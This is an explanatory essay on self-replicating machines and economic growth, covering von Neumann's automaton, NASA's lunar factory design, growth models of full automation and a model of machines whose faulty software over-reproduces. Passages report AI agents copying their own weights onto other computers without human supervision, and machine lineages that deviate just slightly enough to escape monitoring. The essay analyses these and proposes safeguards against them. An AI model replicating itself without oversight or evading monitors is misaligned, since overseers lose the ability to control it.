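# Self-replicating AI machines, economic growth, and the demand for hardware and electricity

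## What does it mean for AI machines to reproduce themselves?

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself using materials and energy from its surroundings. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s, and in 1980 a NASA summer study outlined a self-replicating factory for the Moon. Self-replication matters to economics because it could change how a workforce grows. Human workers take decades to grow up and train, but if machines can build machines, a factory can produce workers that build more factories.

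Besides motors and steel, a factory needs someone to plan and direct the work, inspect the results and repair what breaks. People have mostly done these jobs until now, and AI's role in self-replication is to take them over.

### Copying software, building machines, reproducing an industry

People use the word self-replication for three different things, and only two of them add anything to the stock of machines.

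By self-replication, AI safety researchers usually mean software copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced AI, defines it as an AI agent putting a complete working replica of itself onto other computers without human supervision. The replica consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its application code and the software environment in which both run. The weights sit in a file, and an agent with access to the file system could copy that file and start a second instance, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes. Copying takes few resources and can be useful if servers are standing idle, but it doesn't add servers. If a data centre has 1,000 servers, each able to run one copy of a model at full speed, the 1,001st copy has to share a server, and both copies on that server slow down.

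Machine building does add hardware. Robots assemble another robot, or an automated plant makes another server, and the parent's software is copied onto it. If "machine" means a unit of hardware together with the AI software that runs it, the result is a new machine, called a descendant machine. Robots have helped make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a plant that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open near Lake Yamanaka, where industrial robots would make other industrial robots with about 100 supervisory staff. Such a plant can buy its steel, motors and chips from ordinary suppliers, but it has to stop production if they stop delivering.

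In industrial self-replication, machines together make every part of themselves, along with the tools that make the parts, the furnaces that make the metal and the power plant that runs the furnaces. No single machine has to be able to do all this. An excavator can't make an excavator, but an excavator, a smelter, a machine shop and an assembly robot might jointly make another of each. In *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, Gitik (2018) calls a set of machines M self-replicating if there are resources R for which G(M, R) = M, where G(M, R) is the set of machines that results when M works on R. Gitik calls a subset that can produce the whole set a seed.

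By that standard, the world already has a self-replicating industrial system that includes people. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the published record of the 1980 summer study, describes an industrialized nation as a growing, self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. AI might change how much of the work humans do.

### Von Neumann's automaton

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann answered two old arguments that a machine can't copy itself. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, so each generation should be simpler than the last. The second is that a machine that works from a plan of itself seems to need a plan that contains the plan, and so on forever. The 1949 series appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

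He imagined an automaton floating in a container among an unlimited supply of simple parts, about a dozen kinds of them: girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut, and elements that carry signals. The automaton has three components. The constructor, A, takes a description of any automaton X and builds X by following it. The description, written φ(X), is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. The copier, B, takes any description and makes two copies of it, without acting on its content. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off. None of the three can reproduce. But give the combined machine a description of itself, φ(A + B + C), and this happens:

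1. C starts B, which turns the one description into two.
2. C starts A, which uses up one description and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The new machine, with its description attached, is what the process started from.

The machine therefore has to use the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. The description, φ(A + B + C), covers the constructor, the copier and the controller but not itself, which avoids the endless nesting of plans. As a result, construction alone produces a machine with no description, which can't build a successor, while copying alone produces only more tape. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that cells also use DNA in these two ways, translating it into proteins and separately duplicating it, and that von Neumann had the scheme before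 anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann thought a machine could copy itself by inspecting its own body, but that this would be awkward. A linear chain is easy to copy, but a machine's parts connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones are already listed.

The number of machines that can reproduce grows only if each parent keeps a description of itself. In the three steps above, the parent gives its description away, so only one machine at a time can reproduce. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that B could make three copies, with the parent keeping one. In the 1948 version, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the parent keeps its original. Either way, one machine that can reproduce becomes two, and two become four. Von Neumann also allowed the description to include an extra device D, so that the automaton makes something else besides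 itself. An economy would need that too, since people want goods as well as more machines.

For AI machines, the description would be the hardware's design files and the model's weights. Copying these is easier than building the hardware. In von Neumann's terms, copying software uses the copier (B) without the constructor (A). Even the copier depends on something outside the description, since Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that copying a file takes an operating system, which isn't in the file.

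Von Neumann's logic is sound, but it assumes that parts are freely available. He left the problem of energy for later, and he said that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half.

### Closure

The NASA team used an example to show that a machine supplied with enough ready-made parts can copy itself while doing almost none of the work. The robot in the example makes a working copy of itself every time by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse.

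Closure is the share of the parts, materials, energy and labour needed for a new machine that existing machines supply. The fuse robot's closure is close to zero. The NASA team split what a new machine needs into matter, energy and information (the command and control of the whole process). AI most directly affects information. In 1980 the fallback was for workers on Earth to steer the lunar robots by remote control. The factory would then have copied itself physically but relied on people for the know-how.

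A system with high closure can still depend completely on its suppliers. Suppose a 100-ton factory makes 95% of the mass of each copy, so that each copy needs 5 tons from outside. If every factory builds one copy a year, one factory becomes 1,024 in ten years, and imports grow from 5 tons in the first year to 2,560 tons in the tenth. If suppliers can send only 50 tons a year, however, that is enough for just ten new factories a year, no matter how many already exist. The number of factories then doubles for four years, to 16, and rises by ten a year after that, reaching 76 after ten years instead of 1,024. At 99% closure, the same 50 tons would be enough for fifty new factories a year, so growth would be faster but would still become linear.

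The percentage of its own mass that a system can produce also overstates its independence, because the parts it can't make tend to be light and hard to manufacture, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are known in the space-manufacturing literature as "vitamin parts". A robot that lacks only its chips is nearly complete by weight but can't operate, so it matters how much of the chip supply chain AI can run.

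Closing the gaps is slow because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. According to the NASA team, the process ends only if each part on the list adds, on average, fewer than one new part. If a factory starts with 1,000 parts and each adds an average of 0.5 new ones, the total is a geometric series that converges to 1,000/(1 − 0.5) = 2,000. At 0.9 the total is 10,000, and at 1 or above the list grows without limit. A factory that can make every part on the list may still be unable to make enough of each part, or to make them fast enough.

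### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study developed these ideas into a factory design with estimates of mass and power. A 100-ton seed, very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry, lands on the Moon. Robots pave a disk 120 metres across by melting the soil into basalt slabs. Other robots dig up lunar soil and feed it to a chemical plant, which extracts the elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, an assembly section turns the parts into machines, and a roof of solar cells powers everything. After a year of setting up, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough for one full copy. In the study's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years.

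The 100-ton seed and the one-year replication time were both trial values. The team picked 100 tons partly because NASA could foresee launching that much, and picked one year on similar grounds. It then added up the subsystems and got a seed of 63 to 146 tons drawing between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. Those ranges, which the team called crude, are compatible with the trial values but don't establish them. The one-year replication time is best read as a design target that passed a first check. The description of the factory, φ in von Neumann's notation, came to about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone.

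The team thought full closure was achievable in principle, but suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship the rest from Earth. It calculated that getting the last few percent of raw materials would require processing much more lunar soil. The factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of output to get more than 90% of the elements it needs, by mass. To get all of them, it would have to process 45 kilograms if the designers restricted themselves to 18 elements, or 2,984 kilograms if they used the 84 elements that American industry used.

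Everything in the seed is a capital good, meaning a good used to make other goods, such as a machine tool, a power plant or a chip factory. A ton of output used for consumer goods, such as bread, can't also be used to copy the seed. If the lunar factory turned half of its 100 tons a year into oxygen for astronauts to breathe, 50 tons would remain for copying, and the first copy would take two working years instead of one.

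A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g per year doubles in about 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2. At 5% a year (g = 0.05), it doubles in about 14 years. Von Neumann also built a separate model of an expanding economy to study what determines the growth rate.

The lunar study describes two growth paths. In the first, each factory builds its own copy, so the number doubles every working year and g is 0.69. With the first year spent on setting up, there are 512 factories after ten working years. In the second, all the factories work together on one copy at a time, and each copy starts to help as soon as it is finished. The number eventually grows about 2.7-fold a year, so g is 1 and the doubling time is 0.69 working years. After ten working years there are 12,367 factories, 24 times as many as on the first path, although each factory produces 100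 tons a year in both cases. The faster path assumes perfect cooperation, with no time lost moving parts around a growing site. Neither path can continue forever, because about 3 billion seeds would cover the entire Moon.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and watt-hours measure the total energy it uses over time. A megawatt is a million watts, a gigawatt a billion and a terawatt a trillion. The seed factory's nominal power is 1.7 megawatts. Running at that level for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 14.9 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 149 kilowatt-hours for every kilogram of new factory. Across the study's range for power, that last figure runs from 41 to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A thousand such factories, each at the nominal power, would draw 1.7 gigawatts and use about 15 terawatt-hours a year.

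## Why would machines that build machines change economic growth?

NASA's proposed lunar factories could keep multiplying because they would make nearly everything a new factory needed. An ordinary economy can manufacture more equipment but not more workers. In standard growth theory, this is why investment alone can't raise output forever.

The theory goes back to a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In a common version, yearly output is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of equipment and L is the number of workers. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to operate twice as much equipment. Equipment also wears out in proportion to the stock, so replacing it takes up more and more of the economy's investment.

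Suppose L is 1, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of the equipment wears out each year. When K is 1, output is 1, investment is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so the stock grows at 15% a year. When K is 8, output is only 2, and investment and wear are both 0.4, so growth has stopped. If people then began to invest 40% of output, output would rise by another 41% and level off again.

Rich economies have kept growing because technology makes each worker more productive. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek put the pace at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. They work out what changes if AI lets machines do the workers' jobs.

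### A workforce that the economy can build

In the simplest case, machines and workers are interchangeable:

Y = AK + BL

K is now the number of machines, and B is what one worker produces in a year. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An extra machine adds A to output no matter how many machines there already are, because it doesn't need a worker to operate it.

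A describes the whole supply chain, so a robot that assembles ten robots a year from purchased parts doesn't give A = 10. NASA's lunar factory would take one year to replicate itself, so its A is about 1.

The growth rate follows in two steps. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock changes by s(AK + BL) − dK a year. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d + sBL/K. The last term is the workers' contribution, and it shrinks towards zero as machines come to outnumber people. What remains is

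g = sA − d

Suppose A = 0.5, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1. A thousand machines produce output equivalent to 500 machines a year. Half of it goes to people as consumer goods, and the other half becomes 250 new machines, while 100 old ones wear out. The stock grows at 15% a year and doubles in 4.6 years. With A = 1, s = 0.8 and d = 0.1, it grows at 70% a year and doubles in about one year. A is twice as high in the second case and s is 1.6 times as high, so machines are added 3.2 times as fast relative to the stock. Net growth is nearly five times as fast because wear subtracts the same ten percentage points in both cases.

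Replacing workers doesn't guarantee growth. If A were 0.15 in the first case, reinvestment would add 7.5% a year to the stock of machines, while wear would remove 10%. Machines would wear out faster than they could build replacements, and the stock would settle at the level that the workers' output could support. These values are all illustrative, and estimating A for real industries requires data on what each industry buys from the others.

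### Labour's share of output

The workers' share of output is BL/(AK + BL), which falls towards zero as K grows. If workers initially produce two-thirds of output, then with the first set of values above, output after ten years is six times its starting level and the workers' share is 11%. After twenty years, output is 29 times its starting level and the share is 2%. Each worker still produces B, so the wage is the same as at the start.

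This may be a problem for s, which the formula treats as a constant, because some of the money that pays for automation today comes out of wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, distinguish machines' technical ability to replicate from an economy's ability to finance that replication without workers' savings, which they call breakaway. An economy reaches breakaway when the savings of those who own the equipment and the artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation requires. Before that point, fast automation can undermine itself by shrinking the wages that help fund it. In their model, a step in automation can lower output and still bring breakaway closer if it moves enough income to the owners.

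### Machines that only partly replace workers

Machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people to change economic growth. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap one input for another. If the elasticity is above one, economists call the two inputs gross substitutes, and plenty of machines can make up for a scarcity of workers. If it is below one, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarce input caps output.

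Two formulas that weight machines and workers equally show the difference. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/AK + 0.5/BL). However many machines the economy builds, output never exceeds 2BL, twice what the workers could produce alone in the interchangeable case. With an elasticity of 2, output is (0.5√(AK) + 0.5√(BL))², which grows without limit as machines are added. Output per machine falls, but never below A/4.

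That floor allows lasting growth only if it is high enough. Replacing A with A/4 in the growth formula cuts growth in the faster example from 70% to 10% a year. In the slower example the result is negative, so the machine stock would eventually stop growing. An elasticity slightly above one may therefore be too low. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper on the growth effects and dangers of advanced AI, Growiec and Prettner (2026) make the more general point that the elasticity must exceed a threshold that is above one and depends on the other parameters.

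The evidence that Trammell and Korinek review suggests that the present economy hasn't crossed that threshold, since it puts the elasticity between capital and labour at or below one. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2021 proposed several signs of an approaching growth explosion and found little evidence of them. Growth wasn't speeding up, and computers and software weren't rapidly becoming a larger share of the capital stock. Updating the analysis to 2025 didn't change those conclusions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page updated monthly, follows the same indicators, starting with gross substitutability.

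These data describe technology that still needs people, so they can't establish what would happen under full automation, where machines can do every task in production. But they do mean that the equation Y = AK + BL is a hypothesis about a future economy.

### Automating capital goods alone

The machine stock can grow without human labor if machines replace workers in making capital goods, even if restaurants, hospitals and schools still need people. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human help, so the machine stock K grows at the rate sA − d from the start, while making consumer goods still requires both machines and workers.

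How much consumers gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in the consumer sector. If the two are gross complements there, consumption grows only as fast as technology raises workers' productivity, and even an enormous stock of machines adds little. If they are gross substitutes, consumption grows rapidly and labour's share of income collapses, as before.

At an elasticity of exactly one, consumption keeps growing and labour's share of income stays constant. Suppose machines receive a third of the income in the consumer sector and workers two-thirds. Consumption then grows at a third of the rate of the machine stock. In the example where the machine stock grows at 15% a year, consumption grows at 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years, while workers keep their two-thirds. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a technical possibility because it depends on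 the elasticity being exactly one. They see some resemblance to recent decades, when manufacturing came to use more capital per worker while demand for labour in services stayed high. But they found little sign of such a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

### What happens to wages?

Pay can rise while labour's share of output falls, because output is growing. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the wage rises with the square root of output. If output grows a hundredfold, the wage grows tenfold and labour's share falls to a tenth of what it was.

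Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other, and the natives' total pay rises even though workers in some occupations lose.

Wages can still fall if robots draw equipment away from people. If an owner of capital can either invest it in a sector run entirely by robots or use it to equip human workers, a rise in the robots' productivity leads the owner to move capital to the robot sector until both uses earn the same return. The workers then have less equipment, which lowers their wages. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, doubling the robots' productivity cuts the wage by 29%. In that case, the workers' own productivity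 has to grow at least half as fast as the robots' to keep wages from falling. Wages can also fall because people and machines compete for fixed natural resources such as land.

Even in a fully automated economy, some customers may want a human to do the work. Korinek has suggested that demand for human labour could survive in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Horses lost most of their work to motor vehicles, yet total inflation-adjusted spending on them hasn't disappeared. This is only mildly reassuring, since spending could hold up with far fewer horses. The theory predicts labour's share of income under full automation fairly firmly, but it barely constrains the wage.

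### When robots become worth building

We have assumed so far that cheap and capable machines simply appear, but machines could also come into use because human labour gets expensive. Trammell and Korinek built a small model of this, inspired partly by a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson.

In the model, people can turn a dollar of capital into ordinary equipment, which needs a worker, or into part of a robot that does a worker's job. Let θ be the number of workers that a dollar's worth of robots can replace, so that a robot equal to one worker costs 1/θ dollars. Let α be the share of income that goes to equipment. Building robots pays once

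K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1 − α)

The left side is the amount of equipment per worker, and the right side is the price of a robot multiplied by the ratio of equipment's income to labour's. If α is one-third and a robot that can do any job costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of equipment per worker. At that point the worker earns twice as much as the equipment, because labour receives two-thirds of the income. The wage therefore equals what $1 million of equipment would earn, so an investor with $1 million does equally well buying equipment or a robot. With any more equipment per worker, the robot is the better purchase.

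The robot's price doesn't have to fall for this to happen. If equipment per worker starts at $200,000 and grows by 2% a year, it reaches $500,000 in 46 years. Cutting the robot's price to $500,000 would lower the threshold to $250,000, which the economy would reach in 11 years. Past the threshold, machines and workers are interchangeable at the margin, and adding more capital no longer raises wages. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

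The conclusion depends on the price of a robot staying constant while wages rise. If people build the robots, higher wages make robots more expensive, and the threshold keeps rising. The price can stay low if robots build the robots instead. *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) therefore includes a "self-replication condition" on the production of robot services among the assumptions under which labour's share falls to zero. It also assumes that people can accumulate claims on physical capital without limit, whereas human skills stay tied to the person who has them.

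Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* set out the original argument, which relies on computers getting cheaper. At first, computers are too expensive to replace anyone and mostly help people at work, so wages rise. Once a computer that can do a person's job is cheap enough, owners build as many as they can profitably use, and wages start to fall with computer prices.

Hanson chose cautious numbers. He assumed that labour accounts for 25% of output, ordinary computers for 2% and other capital for 50%. He also assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine intelligence, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, while with it the economy grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep jobs worth 5% of output, the doubling time is 27 months.

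Two effects multiply to produce this tenfold acceleration. Falling computer prices now affect 27% of the economy's inputs instead of 2%, which raises growth about fivefold. The economy can also reinvest in its workforce, which roughly doubles growth again. The second effect depends on the first. If computer prices stayed constant, the same formula would give growth of only 4.3% a year with machine intelligence, because Hanson assumed that returns diminish even when all inputs grow together. In Y = AK + BL, returns do not diminish when all inputs grow together, so replication alone can sustain fast growth.

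In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later essay for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, Robin Hanson separated the two effects. He wrote that making workers as fast as the economy needs them, instead of raising and educating them, could double or quadruple growth rates. He expected cheaper computing to raise growth further.

### Replication and improvement

If A stays fixed, each generation of machines builds the next at the same pace, so the stock grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. If A rises, each generation builds the next one faster, and the doubling time shrinks.

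If A again starts at 0.5 but grows by 5% a year, with s = 0.5 and d = 0.1 as before, the stock's doubling time falls from 4.6 years at the beginning to 2.2 years after a decade and 1.2 years after two. Over the twenty years the stock grows about 730-fold, compared with 20-fold if A stays constant. In this example engineers improve the machines at a steady pace, however many machines there are to help them.

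Growth could speed up even more if the machines themselves raise A, since a larger stock of them would raise it faster. In *Data-Driven Automation*, a 2026 paper on learning from data, growth is finite if only capital or only data accumulates, but has no upper limit when each adds to the other. Hanson got a similar result by letting technology improve with production experience. Cutting labour's share from 25% to 24.1% then reduced the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24% the model no longer had a steady growth rate. Because a change of one percentage point affects the result so much, the model is better evidence that feedback matters than of how fast growth would be.

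Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, estimated how much automation would set off such a process. Their model combines reinvestment with feedback from AI that helps improve software, chips and other technology. Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that threshold as automating a task in the production of final goods.

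The 13% threshold is low partly because Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of one between tasks, which rules out a few tasks that only humans can do holding back the rest. Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to run away.

A also cannot rise forever. Moving a ton of ore or flipping a bit takes some minimum amount of energy, so a machine with a given power supply can do only a limited amount of physical work. Replication at fixed A is a more modest assumption and still gives growth rates far above today's.

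### Hardware and software

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) builds this physical limit into a different growth model. The model divides inputs into hardware, which performs actions, and software, which directs them, rather than into capital and labour. Hardware includes human muscle, ordinary machinery and compute, the processing capacity of chips. Software includes human thinking and computer programs. Production always needs both hardware and software, but people and machines can, in principle, replace each other within each category.

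Two centuries of mechanization didn't make workers redundant because engines replaced only muscle, which left human thinking as the scarce input and raised its value. Programs that replace thinking would remove that scarcity. Because software is easy to copy, it would spread until it used all the available computers. Hardware would then be the only scarce input, and in the long run the economy would grow at the same rate as compute.

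Growiec and colleagues fitted the model to American data for 1968 to 2019 and found that software had grown by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. The elasticity of substitution between human thinking and computer programs was 0.36, which makes them strong complements. Full automation would require this elasticity to rise above one. The 0.36 figure is weaker evidence than a direct estimate, because the economists chose the elasticities to reproduce average growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between mental and manual work. But it agrees with the other evidence that machines still depend on people.

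In that case, Growiec and colleagues expect the economy to grow by 20–30% a year, compared with 2–3% now. Output would double every 2.3 to 3.5 years. Growiec and Prettner apply the same range to robots as well as compute. They assume energy and other supporting hardware remain plentiful enough not to limit growth.

The range extrapolates from the past pace of Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in chips. The 2024 paper also cites much faster growth, 58% a year, in general-purpose computing capacity since the 1980s. In both cases, chipmakers could draw on a human economy far larger than their own industry for materials, power and customers. They also benefited from better designs, which count as additional hardware in the hardware–software model and would raise A in Y = AK + BL. In a fully automated economy, compute would have to grow out of the machines' own output. If half of that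 output went into new machines and a tenth of the stock wore out each year, 25% growth would require A = 0.7, meaning each machine would produce output equivalent to one new machine about every 17 months.

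## Who decides how much output becomes new machines, and what happens if the machines do?

So far we have assumed that people choose s, the share of output that goes into new machines. If AI runs the factories, its software carries out that choice, and a fault could send too much output into new machines. A machine with that fault would also copy itself more than a sound machine would.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) found in a model that unless buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a "stark failure" of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

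### How much hardware is efficient?

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good. The economy uses H units of hardware and E units of electricity to produce F(H, E) units of output each period. It can turn each unit of output into one unit of hardware or one unit of the consumption good. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Hardware lasts one period, so the economy has to replace all of it each period. Electricity is fixed at E = 1 to represent limited natural resources.

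Consumption is whatever remains after replacing the hardware:

C = F(H, 1) − H

Each additional unit of hardware takes one unit of output to replace every period. It raises consumption as long as it adds more than one unit to output, so consumption is highest where the marginal product of hardware is exactly one.

For example, suppose F = 4HE/(H + E) and E = 1. Output is then 4H/(H + 1), and the marginal product of hardware is 4/(H + 1)², which equals one when H = 1.

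| Hardware | Output | Consumption | Marginal product of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

At H = 3, the economy spends its whole output on replacing hardware. It can't sustain any more than that. (This function relaxes one of the model's technical assumptions, an Inada condition under which the marginal product of hardware rises without limit as hardware becomes scarce. Here it never exceeds 4, which changes neither of the outcomes discussed below.)

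If people run the factories, competitive markets reach the efficient point without a planner. Suppose each firm owns one unit of hardware and the consumption good costs 1. Hardware must then also cost 1, because firms would make only hardware if it sold for more and none if it sold for less. Electricity costs what an extra unit of it adds to output, which is also 1 in this example. Each firm pays 2 for its hardware and electricity and sells 2 units of output, so it breaks even. Households own the electricity, sell it for 1, and spend that on the one unit of the consumption good.

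### Software that sets the split

When software decides how each firm divides its output, Ely and Szentes describe the software by a single number, h. A machine with software h puts its first h units of output into hardware and the rest into consumption goods, and loads a copy of its own software onto every unit of hardware it builds. If h = 1, the machine replaces itself and then makes only consumption goods. If h = 1.5, a machine that gets one unit of electricity makes 1.5 descendant machines and only half a unit of consumption goods.

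People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one. Ely and Szentes consider this the best case for humans. Nothing in the model competes with people or desires to reproduce. A larger h could result from a copying error.

The test for whether an economy can survive such errors comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose that a tiny fraction of the machines, too few to affect prices, comes out with altered software. Ordinary machines replace themselves one for one, so if an altered machine leaves more than one descendant per generation, its line outgrows the others. The economy is evolutionarily stable if no altered machine can do this, and unstable otherwise.

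### Buyers who can read the software

If buyers can see each machine's h, they can pay different prices for machines with different h. Suppose that machines with h up to 1 sell for 1, and machines with a higher h sell for nothing. In the example, a firm with an h = 1.5 machine could spend 1 on electricity for it. The firm would get 1.5 machines that it can't sell and half a unit of consumption goods, and so lose 0.5. Running the machine on any other amount of electricity would also lose money, so the firm does best to leave it off. At h = 1.01 the loss would be only 0.01, but a profit-maximizing firm would still leave the machine off. The altered machines therefore build nothing and disappear.

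Seeing the software isn't enough, because the prices also have to be right. If every machine sells for 1 regardless of its software, copies are worth as much as consumption goods. The firm with the h = 1.5 machine then breaks even like everyone else and gives the machine the full unit of electricity. Its line grows by half each generation, so one machine becomes about 58 after ten. Both sets of prices are consistent with the efficient economy, since nobody trades altered machines there until an error occurs. Ely and Szentes write in their introduction that market forces push down the prices of machines that over-reproduce, but their theorem proves the weaker claim that some prices would keep the efficient economy stable.

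### Buyers who can't

If buyers know nothing about a machine's software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. In the efficient economy, each machine gets one unit of electricity, enough to produce two units of output, so any machine with h above 1 outgrows the rest. At h = 2, its descendants double in number every generation and produce nothing for consumers.

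The model then has two equilibria. One is the efficient economy, which is unstable. The other, shown in the bottom row of the table, has three units of hardware, no consumption, and software that never progresses to making consumption goods. Each machine receives a third of a unit of electricity and produces one unit of output, which it uses to replace itself. Output is 50% higher than in the efficient economy, but it consists entirely of machines. The price of electricity falls to zero, so the households that own the electricity have no income.

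This second economy is stable because each machine gets so little electricity that it can produce at most one unit, and so leave at most one descendant. A machine with h = 0.9 would make some consumption goods but leave only 0.9 descendants, so its line would die out. Even a machine with the original, efficient software would have nothing left for consumers after replacing itself, and its line would neither shrink nor grow.

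### A noisy reading

Real buyers would be somewhere in between, because they might not understand a machine's code but could still observe how it performs. In the third version of the model, before buyers purchase any of a machine's descendants, they see an estimate of how many machines it produced. The estimate is the true number plus a random error between −a and a.

Since ordinary machines each produce one copy, their readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers have no reason to doubt a machine whose reading is in that range. Suppose that they treat any reading above it as proof of altered software and scrap the whole batch. A parent with software h escapes if its error is no larger than 1 + a − h. If G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, the average number of surviving copies per generation is

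h · G(1 + a − h)

Ely and Szentes use this as a lower bound on the altered machine's fitness, because scrapping every suspicious batch is the harshest response available. If the bound exceeds 1 for any h, the efficient economy is unstable.

Suppose a = 0.1 and the errors follow a triangular distribution, in which small errors are common and errors near ±0.1 are rare. For h up to 1.1, the chance of escape is 1 − (h − 1)²/0.02.

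| Software (h) | Chance that a batch escapes | Surviving copies per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 99.9% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 98% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |

Buyers stop machines that make many extra copies of themselves, but machines that make only a few can spread. Halving a machine's deviation from h = 1 halves its extra copies but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter. However small a is, some deviation is therefore small enough to spread, and Ely and Szentes conclude that the machine-only economy is the only stable one unless monitoring is perfect.

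The theorem doesn't give a timescale. At 1.005 copies a generation, a line takes 140 generations to double relative to ordinary machines, and about 470 to go from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. If a generation took a year, as in NASA's lunar factory, the second change would take nearly five centuries. With triangular errors and strict scrapping, the fastest-growing deviation gains roughly a²/2 per generation, so better monitoring that reduces a from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the growth a hundred times slower and lengthens the doubling time to about 14,000 generations. Lax scrapping would let larger deviations through and speed up the process. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient economy can't resist small invasions and that the machine-only economy can, but they don't trace the path from one to the other.

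### How much depends on the noise?

The proof relies on errors near their upper limit being very rare. The slope of the fitness bound at h = 1 is 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of the error at that limit. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it falls to zero there. The slope is therefore 1, and a slightly larger h always increases fitness.

If all errors between −a and a are equally likely, the density at the edge is 1/(2a) and the slope is 1 − 1/(2a), which is negative whenever a is below 0.5. With a = 0.1, a machine with h = 1.01 has a 5% chance of detection and leaves about 0.96 surviving copies on average. The bound no longer shows that the efficient economy is unstable, and if buyers scrapped every suspicious batch, the altered machines would die out.

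A bigger problem appears when the error in the readings follows a bell curve. A bell curve has no cutoff, so an ordinary machine could in principle produce any reading, however extreme. Buyers in the model start out certain that every machine is ordinary, and a very improbable reading doesn't change their minds. They would pay full price for a machine whose parent appeared to have made five copies. Buyers who knew that software errors sometimes happen would be more suspicious.

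They could also scrap some machines that are probably fine. If errors are again triangular with a = 0.1, a regulator could order owners to scrap every batch that reads above 1.095, instead of 1.1. Machines with h = 1.005 would then lose 0.5% of their batches and just replace themselves. Machines with h = 1 or h = 1.01 would each leave 0.999 surviving copies, so neither type could spread. The economy would stay close to the efficient point, and consumption would fall by about half a percent.

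Ely and Szentes don't consider such a rule, and competitive firms wouldn't adopt it on their own. A batch with a reading of 1.097 is almost certainly sound, so its owner would lose money by scrapping it, while everyone would share the benefit. The result is a strong argument against leaving the problem to prices, but a much weaker argument that people couldn't solve it, at least if machines can't tamper with their own readings.

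Buyers in the model see only one reading from one parent, but they could also keep better records. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records of the components that later versions inherit, such as instructions, memories and tools. A similar record for machines would let buyers average the readings of a whole family. A line of machines has to become numerous before it can do much damage, so by then buyers would have many readings to average. With the triangular errors above, a single reading has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which easily hides an excess of 0.01. The average of 1,000 related readings has a standard error of 0.0013, so an excess of 0.01 would be nearly eight times the standard error.

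### Copying, reprogramming and growth

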